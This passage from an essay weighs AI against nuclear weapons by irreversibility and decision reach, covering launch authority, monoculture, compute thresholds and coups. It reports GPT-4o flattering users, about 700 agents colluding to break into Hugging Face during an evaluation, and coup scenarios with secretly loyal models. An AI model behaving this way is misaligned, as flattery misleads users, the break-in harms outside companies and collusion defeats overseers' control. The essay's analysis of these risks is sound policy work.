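The first term in the brackets is the chance that all five refuse, and the second is the chance that exactly one obeys. Real crews train to obey a valid order, so the true figure would be much closer to 100 percent. Counting the ten officers as ten people who could stop the launch would therefore be a mistake.

### Fewer people who can start a war

The designers of this system also wanted to limit who could give an order, so it looks more reckless if we count only the people who can stop one. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority to a 1948 policy document. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* explains that President Truman adopted the practice to restrain his generals. Since the 1960s, electronic locks have also prevented crews from using weapons without authorisation.

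If only one person can order retaliation, an enemy might escape it by killing that person first. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and the government withdrew much of that permission after the Cold War. Advance permission made retaliation more certain, but it also increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

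One proposal would add checks only where there is time for them. Before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the defence secretary would have to confirm the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify it was legal. Either official could then stop a first strike. Blair considers this one of the stronger reforms, though he warns that the legal check could become a formality.

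He would also get rid of the silo-based missiles, because a president may feel forced to fire them before an attack destroys them. Submarines are much harder to find and can wait for months. Supporters of the present system reply that a president is already free to wait, and that being able to launch promptly helps deter an attack. The ten-minute deadline comes from where governments keep their missiles and what they plan to do with them, as well as from the missiles' speed.

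American policy requires a human to make the decision, and Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment, notes that President Biden and President Xi endorsed this principle in 2024. But it is unclear how much the president would really decide. Blair describes the response to an apparent attack as following a prepared script, with strong pressure to approve retaliation. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and a president who has six minutes to judge whether a warning is real may only be approving what the machines and the checklist already indicate. Dumbacher likewise thinks the main danger from AI is that it will feed inaccurate information into the system, not that someone will give it the launch codes.

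### A flattering update and a break-in

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. In one widely shared conversation, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

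OpenAI explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release because the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. A few people inside the company could have stopped the release, and the testers had given them a reason to, but hardly anyone outside knew there was a decision to make.

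OpenAI could withdraw the model but not the advice it had already given. The mistake was easy to spot because users could see the flattery, and they joked about it online. If an update had made the model slightly worse at recognising a medical emergency, people might not have noticed for months, and OpenAI would have had no reason to withdraw it until they did.

METR's report of August 2026 describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. People at OpenAI decided to run the evaluation, but nobody there decided to attack Hugging Face. The other 500 or so agents took no part, but this did not prevent the attack, just as three reluctant missile crews would not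 prevent a launch.

| | Presidential launch order | ChatGPT update | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Potentially billions, depending on the targets and the enemy's response | Up to about 500 million weekly users, most of them slightly | One company directly, and possibly its users |
| Time to take effect | Minutes to launch, about half an hour to land | One or two days | A few days |
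| Who could stop it | Nobody with the legal power to overrule it | A few OpenAI employees | Staff at either company, once they noticed |
| Chance of recall | None for missiles, good for bombers | High for the model, none for its past advice | High for the agents, none for the break-in |
| Does a human decide? | Yes, perhaps under great pressure | Yes | Not on the attack itself |

These parts don't combine into a sensible total. If we divided the number of people affected by the hours taken, an update that reached 500 million people in two days would score about 10 million an hour, the same as a nuclear attack that reached five million people in half an hour. The update would expose people to flattery, which is far less harmful than the burns caused by the attack, so any count of people affected needs a separate measure of how badly the decision affects them.

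### When everyone asks the same model

A developer's decision reaches further when other institutions rely on its model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that a single disease can destroy. Suppose that ten banks use different systems to detect fraud, and that each system has a 5 percent chance of missing a new kind of scam. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten banks miss it is:

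0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

If all ten banks use the same system, the chance that they all miss the scam is 5 percent. The expected number of banks that miss it is 0.5 whether they share a system or use separate ones, so comparing averages would show no difference. But a bank in trouble can borrow from the others, unless all ten are in trouble at once.

Buying from different suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar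 mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them in different ways.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone and some of the official answers may be wrong. Human recruiters share prejudices too, so a model should be compared with the people it replaces. Still, the finding suggests that in the bank example, ten banks with ten different models could have a chance of failing together somewhere between the two extremes.

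In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that was too late for the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. A shared system can also spread a repair quickly, as when OpenAI restored the earlier version of ChatGPT for everyone within about a day. Shared systems are therefore most dangerous when a failure also blocks the repair.

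### Power for small groups

So far the person making the decision has run a country or a company, but technology may also extend the reach of people with no official position. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has also worked on AI, suggests that as people understand the world better, individuals and small groups gain more power both to improve it and to damage it. He asks how many people someone like Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, could kill with future technology.

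He is concerned about what he calls a recipe for ruin, simple and cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says that nobody knows of one today. But he thinks people will probably find one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that AI far more capable than humans would probably make this happen sooner.

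Such a recipe would make the number of people who can start a disaster more important than the number who can stop it. Suppose that a million people could follow the recipe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year:

1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

If only nine people had the same ability and the same small chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them would use it would be about 1 in 110,000. The comparison shows why someone is likely to make even a very unlikely choice when enough people can. It isn't an estimate of the risk of nuclear war, because national leaders are not a random sample of the population.

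Much depends on whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen admits that he relies partly on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a better feel than economists for what matter can do, and so find the idea more plausible. In 1945, anyone who hadn't studied nuclear physics would have found it absurd that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city. He adds that a recipe's danger depends on defences. A pathogen that would devastate one population might do nothing to one that was already immune, so it matters whether people develop the vaccine or the weapon first.

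History gives some reason for doubt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a vast scale and had money, laboratories and trained chemists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 14 people, and its attempt to spread anthrax two years earlier failed. Written instructions weren't enough, and MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about the bomb. But this is reassuring only while practical skill is scarce, and AI that could guide beginners through laboratory work might make it more common.

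### Power for whoever controls the AI

AI could also extend the reach of people who are already powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. People who seize power have always needed others to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the heads of the army and the KGB, tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. A leader who used AI systems as soldiers and officials might not face such refusals.

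Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. An executive at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve the executive's own interests. If that model then helped to train its successors, it might pass the hidden loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems that the army buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and plan a coup with the equivalent of thousands of experts in strategy and hacking.

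Proposed safeguards against AI-enabled coups include rules that forbid AI systems from helping with them, audits for hidden loyalties, and arrangements that give several groups access to the most capable systems. The danger depends on AI better than any available in 2026, and on institutions that give it weapons or authority before they can check whom it serves. Armies are often slow to adopt new equipment, but a rival's progress could make them hurry. Auditors don't yet have a reliable way to detect a loyalty that a skilled developer wants to hide.

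*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that obedient AI could make this problem worse. People who can reliably control AGI could use it to take power secretly or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders, and the paper expresses doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. Nielsen similarly thinks the power an AI system confers matters more than whether it has an operator, since an obedient system could do enormous damage for a dictator or a cult.

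The remedies for the two dangers conflict, because fear of recipes for ruin is a reason to keep the most capable AI in a few hands, while fear of coups is a reason to spread it more widely. Davidson and his co-authors' idea of shared access is a compromise, since it gives access to several institutions that can watch one another, but not to everyone. It would work best if several people could block a dangerous use but none could start one alone. The American launch system only partly meets this standard, because it prevents a missile officer from starting a war alone but not the president.

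### Would AI absorb power?

Both dangers assume that some human is still in charge. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* that more capable AI would increasingly take power from people rather than give it to them. He says meaningful human control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks this would be essentially impossible with superintelligent AI, and that whoever built it first would not control it for long.

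His main analogy is a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for what feels like eight hours, the company works for almost 17 days. Well-meaning employees can't wait that long for every answer, so they find ways around the executive and make more and more decisions themselves. The executive can lose control without anyone rebelling. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

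Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a step in this argument. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence tend to treat a more capable system as a more powerful one, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think power follows automatically from capability. A brilliant adviser with no money, staff or authority to sign anything has very little power. In their view, safety depends mostly on the institutions, incentives and rules that determine what a system may do.

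A milder version of their view is that AI will take over small decisions and leave the large ones to people. According to a passage that readers debated at the newsletter Understanding AI, military AI will control tactics, as a self-driving car controls its steering, while generals still choose where on the battlefield to fight and what to attack. One reader objected that this assumes a limit on AI's intelligence without justifying it. Even without superior intelligence, whoever handles the details can influence the larger choice. A general who sees only three options prepared by an AI system still decides, but within limits set by the system.

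Aguirre's executive, like a president with six minutes to answer a warning of attack, holds all the formal authority but may end up approving what a faster system has prepared. Blair would make waiting safe by relying on submarines that an enemy can't easily destroy. Companies could similarly require human approval before their AI systems take any step that would be hard to undo. But while submarines can wait a week without any loss, a company that waits may lose customers to a rival whose AI acts without approval.

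## Are structural measures better than energetic ones?

Five tests help in choosing between energetic measures, such as yield, and structural ones, such as irreversibility and the reach of decisions. Does the measure track what people care about? Can an outsider observe it? Do different people get the same answer when they apply it? Does it apply to both nuclear weapons and AI? Is it hard for an interested party to manipulate?

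Energy is less relevant when we compare bombs with anything else. The world's data centres use about as much energy in a year as all atmospheric nuclear tests released, but we can't infer from this which matters more. Structural measures are more closely tied to the consequences. People who worry about nuclear war or losing control of AI are worried about irreparable losses and decisions that nobody else can stop, which irreversibility and reach roughly describe.

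Energy is much easier to observe than practical irreversibility. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion on another continent, and electricity meters measure how much energy a data centre uses. It is harder to tell whether a change is irreversible in practice, because in most cases nobody has tried to undo it.

Structural measures also need judgment, so two careful people may score the same case differently. A related exercise gives an idea of how much. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty methods of governing AI systems after their release, on a four-point scale of how ready each method is. A second person independently rated seven of them, matched Ansari on five and differed by one point on the other two. Statisticians correct such figures for lucky agreement with Cohen's kappa:

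κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters agreed on 71.4 percent of the methods, and Ansari reports a kappa of 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39 percent:

(0.714 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.53

Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.74. With only seven methods, one more disagreement would have lowered the unweighted kappa to about 0.3. Physicists also disagree about bomb yields, but they can state the limits of their disagreement. A 1985 Los Alamos review estimated the Hiroshima bomb's yield at 15 kilotons, plus or minus about 20 percent.

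We can measure both technologies in joules, but for AI, energy is only an input. Structural questions work better for comparing the two. For example, we can ask who could have stopped a missile launch or an update to ChatGPT.

People can manipulate either kind of measure. In 1966 American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a cavern inside a Mississippi salt dome, and the cavern weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. A company that wants to look accountable can set up a safety board with veto power and appoint members who will never use it.

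### Can we trust a measure without a unit?

The most obvious objection to structural measures is that they have no unit, as the Doomsday Clock shows. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded, sets the clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight this year, its closest ever, while it stood at 12 minutes in the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis. Twelve minutes is about 8.5 times as long as 85 seconds, but that doesn't mean the world is now 8.5 times as dangerous, because the clock's seconds don't measure time or probability. Nobody can use the clock to compare one danger with another, though it attracts attention very well.

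Structural measures also depend on institutions. If Congress adopted the proposal to let two officials stop a nuclear first strike, the number of people with the legal power to stop one would rise from zero to two, but the warheads would not change. A critic could therefore say that the measure describes American law rather than nuclear weapons.

I think the critic is partly right, but a technology also limits which institutions are possible. Lawmakers can easily add a veto to a decision that takes eight hours but can hardly add one to a decision that takes six minutes. It therefore makes sense to compare the best safeguards each technology allows, as well as those in place today. The dependence on institutions is even an advantage for a government, which can change its laws but not the energy in a nucleus.

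The choice of measure can also assume the conclusion. A person who already believes that AI is the greater threat might choose "ability to resist human control", on which a bomb would score zero, just as it did on tests of cognitive capability. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include practical irreversibility in their definition of transformative change, so anyone who uses that definition learns nothing by finding that transformative technologies are hard to undo. The best protection is to choose the measure first and test it on technologies whose importance people already agree about. If it ranks credit cards above electricity, for example, it needs to be fixed before anyone applies it to AI.

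### Time to reverse and number of vetoes

Proxies with units can answer some of these objections, because anyone can compare the resulting figures. The natural proxy for irreversibility is the time it would take to undo a change. OpenAI needed a few days to withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and South Africa needed less than two years to take its bombs apart.

But the result depends on when we count a change as reversed. Some of CrowdStrike's customers were still repairing computers days after it withdrew its faulty update. Hiroshima regained its population in little more than a decade, but that did not reverse the deaths. The time to reverse is infinite for a released model, which nobody can recall, but also for a deleted holiday photograph, so the proxy still needs a separate measure of how much the change matters.

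We can measure the reach of a decision by counting the people who could each stop it. If three people each have an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, the decision goes through 51 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same AI briefing, they may approve or refuse together, in which case it goes through 80 percent of the time, although the count is still three. The count also leaves out what each person risks by refusing. An employee who would lose their job for objecting has a weaker veto than a judge with tenure.

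### Where energy works well

Energy is clearly the best measure for comparing weapons of the same class. A planner can usefully compare two warheads by converting their yields to equivalent megatonnage, whereas both would score about the same on irreversibility.

Energy is also a good basis for agreements between governments that distrust each other. After the 1974 agreement to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, American officials suspected for years that Soviet tests exceeded the limit, because their seismic signals were so strong. Many seismologists thought geology explained the strong signals. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's site with instruments close to the blast.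 The treaty came into force in 1990 with rules that allowed on-site measurement.

The argument lasted more than a decade, but it was about a number, and both governments accepted that an experiment could settle it. A similar experiment is hard to imagine for two governments that disagree about whether a change is practically irreversible.

Electricity use could help inspectors of AI in a similar way. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Inspectors would learn that somebody was running many chips, but not what the chips were doing.

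### A scorecard with three winners

Some people will still want one overall ranking. The scorecard below ranks nuclear weapons, electricity and the AI systems of 2026 on three measures, where 3 is the highest. The ranks are illustrative and based on rough judgments, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

| | Peak harm | Breadth | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | 1 | 2 |
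| Electricity | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AI of 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Nuclear weapons come first on peak harm because a large war could starve billions of people. AI comes second because current systems might help someone carry out a major attack. Electricity comes last if we count electrocutions and fires, but it might rank above AI if we also counted deaths in a very long blackout. Electricity comes first on breadth because almost every home and workplace in rich countries uses it, while about a fifth of American firms say they use AI and nine governments own nuclear weapons. Electricity also comes first on irreversibility because many people would die if the supply disappeared. The nuclear powers could dismantle their warheads but show no sign of agreeing to do so, and most firms could still manage without AI.

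To combine the ranks, we multiply each by a weight and add up the results. With weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, nuclear weapons score:

(0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 2.3

| Weights for harm, breadth and irreversibility | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30 and 10 percent | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30, 60 and 10 percent | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

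Swapping the weights for harm and breadth reverses the whole ranking. The choice of weights depends on how much a person cares about the worst case compared with everyday life, so no evidence about bombs or computers could show which weights are right.

No choice of weights puts AI ahead of both other technologies on these ranks. AI ranks midway between them on harm and breadth and below both on irreversibility, so at least one of them always scores as high or higher. But this result is fragile, because ranks give only an order, and adding them up assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. If we scored AI at 2.8 instead of 2 on harm and breadth, the order on each measure would stay the same, but with weights of 45 percent for harm, 45 for breadth and 10 for irreversibility, AI would come first with about 2.6, against 2.1 for electricity and 2.0 for nuclear weapons.

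The overall result also depends on the ranks. Because nobody can recall a released model, someone might rank AI highest on irreversibility, with electricity second and nuclear weapons third. With equal weights, AI would then move from last place to first.

Without weights, we can call one technology bigger overall only if it ranks at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. None of the three technologies meets this condition. We can still say that nuclear weapons have higher peak harm and much less breadth than electricity, and for many purposes this is more useful than a total.

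The ranks would change for the AI that developers hope to build. If such a system could end humanity, do most kinds of work and keep a regime in power indefinitely, it would match or beat the others on all three measures, so it would come first or tie for first however the measures were weighted. But those ranks would depend on forecasts. When two people disagree about whether AI is bigger than the bomb, one may mean today's AI and the other the AI that developers hope to build.

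### Three lenses and a nuclear winter

One response is to keep the measures separate. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with earlier technologies in terms of risk, transformation and continuity. On risk, AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, though not its physics, because some failures would be catastrophic and irreversible. On transformation, it resembles the Industrial Revolution, with automation now reaching mental work. On continuity, it is the next step after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones.

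Judging a technology by its risk roughly means giving more weight to peak harm, while judging it by how much it transforms society roughly means giving more weight to breadth. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be manageable and its worst possible effects to be extreme. Nuclear weapons have followed that pattern so far. They endangered all of civilisation, but daily life went on under deterrence and treaties. A measure based on typical effects would therefore miss most of what worries people about nuclear weapons.

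He also proposes signs that AI is breaking from the historical pattern, such as AI systems improving their own training without human oversight, or harm growing faster than the ability to control it. These signs are useful because people could check for them before a catastrophe.

His claim that no past transition was beyond control is weaker. It relies on seven examples, from the invention of writing to the internet, and we could only have observed transitions that humanity survived. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. Disease and conquest killed a large majority of the people of the Americas, so whether societies "absorbed" the change depends on which societies we count.

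Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack raise another objection to the usual nuclear comparison in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024). They argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. People who compare AI with a missile attack imagine one sudden event that either destroys everything or doesn't happen. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think this all-or-nothing picture made the Cold War arms race more dangerous. They see AI as a disruption of global systems, in which disinformation, polarisation and fake media set off further harms.

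*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores how such harms might together cause a catastrophe by making each other worse. For example, disinformation might help a few companies avoid regulation, and their growing wealth might then buy more influence over what people read. Scoring each harm separately and adding the scores would therefore underestimate the total harm.

Nuclear winter is a good argument against relying on energy, because explosive yield is a poor guide to how many people would starve. There may also be a threshold below which the worst effects never start. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes newer scenarios of limited nuclear war that might not trigger an irreversible winter.

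But a nuclear winter would begin with a war and so have a clear start, unlike a slow loss of trust. The comparison is not reassuring either, because by some estimates the winter would kill far more people than the explosions. The essay is also about the AI of early 2024. Since then, AI agents have broken into outside companies within days, so sudden harm from AI is no longer purely hypothetical, although nothing so far comes close to a nuclear attack.

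### What is the nuclear comparison good for?

Most researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons are looking for policy lessons, so they may not need the two to be equal in scale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web, then checked the reference lists of the works she had selected. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, drew explicitly on a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

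She found four problem areas. Some researchers study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew a bomb might be possible and tried to delay or control it. Others borrow ideas about arms races and deterrence. Many look to nuclear treaties and inspectors as models for international institutions. The newest work is about domestic safety rules and draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations, including laws on who pays after an accident.

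Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons don't require the two to be closely similar, although critics often say they are too different for the comparison to help. One such use is to supply concepts. For example, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's systems.

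Another use is to learn from failure. Under the American Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. Some researchers conclude that rivals would reject an AI treaty that did the same. The plan also shows that governments once seriously considered giving up control of their most powerful technology, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

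None of these uses depends on how big AI is. A person could learn from the Baruch Plan whether they think AI is much less dangerous than the bomb or much more dangerous. But Hatz's selection probably makes the analogy look somewhat more fruitful than it is, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and sceptics have less reason to study one. Researchers can also find a lesson useful long before anyone has shown that it works for AI.

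### Counting chips like plutonium

Any agreement on AI would need something for inspectors to count. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Union backs a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Nuclear inspectors count material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency designs its checks to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough to make a bomb.

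For AI, the closest equivalent is the advanced chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. One would require licensing or monitoring for anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would also regulate training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. We can check how these limits fit together by assuming, as before, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

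16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds ≈ 5 years

A group just under the chip limit could therefore pass the lower training limit in less than three weeks, but would need five years of continuous work to reach the ban. Counting chips gives inspectors time, much as counting plutonium does.

The comparison has limits. Girish Sastry and his colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no exact nuclear equivalent. Seizing the chips after a release doesn't recover the model. Chips can also be reused to train another model, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. And because chips keep improving, inspectors would have to keep revising how much each one counts.

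AI and nuclear weapons also differ in who owns them. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero, who would rather have governments agree on how to behave than try to limit who has the technology. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but had to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar duty to announce the start of large training runs, though governments would still have to agree on what counts as "large".

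### Where should the law draw the line?

Lawmakers have usually defined "large" by training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer has extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold for reporting to the US government at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order, but California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same threshold.

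The European threshold is now backed by enforcement powers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Amendments in July delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

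The danger that concerned European lawmakers is largely structural. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that, under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on how the developer releases it and whether people can remove its safeguards. Training compute measures none of these directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

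Compute has some of the same advantages as yield. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as an objective quantity that lets regulators step in before a dangerous capability appears. Regulating by compute also spares small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

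The best-known critic, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for regulators to rely on. Developers can also get around a threshold. Ansari lists four ways that Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more computation for each answer. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴, well below the European threshold, if the model generates longer reasoning or many candidate answers.

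Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British approaches all relied on these figures, with no independent technical check. Outsiders can estimate a model's compute, but when the developer publishes no details, Epoch AI infers it from the model's benchmark scores. Such an estimate can't then serve as independent evidence of how capable the model is.

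A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months, a run that only the leading company can afford today will be a tenth the size of the largest run in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and European governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

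Regulators should raise the compute threshold as training runs grow if they want to examine only the most advanced models, but lower it over time if they want to catch every model that could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over three years.

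*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and others would accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as a first filter to select models for closer evaluation. Regulators could then ask structural questions, such as how many people a failure would affect and whether the developer could still withdraw the model, about a few dozen models instead of thousands. The filter could still miss a small model that would have failed the closer evaluation, because nobody would have to evaluate models below the compute threshold.
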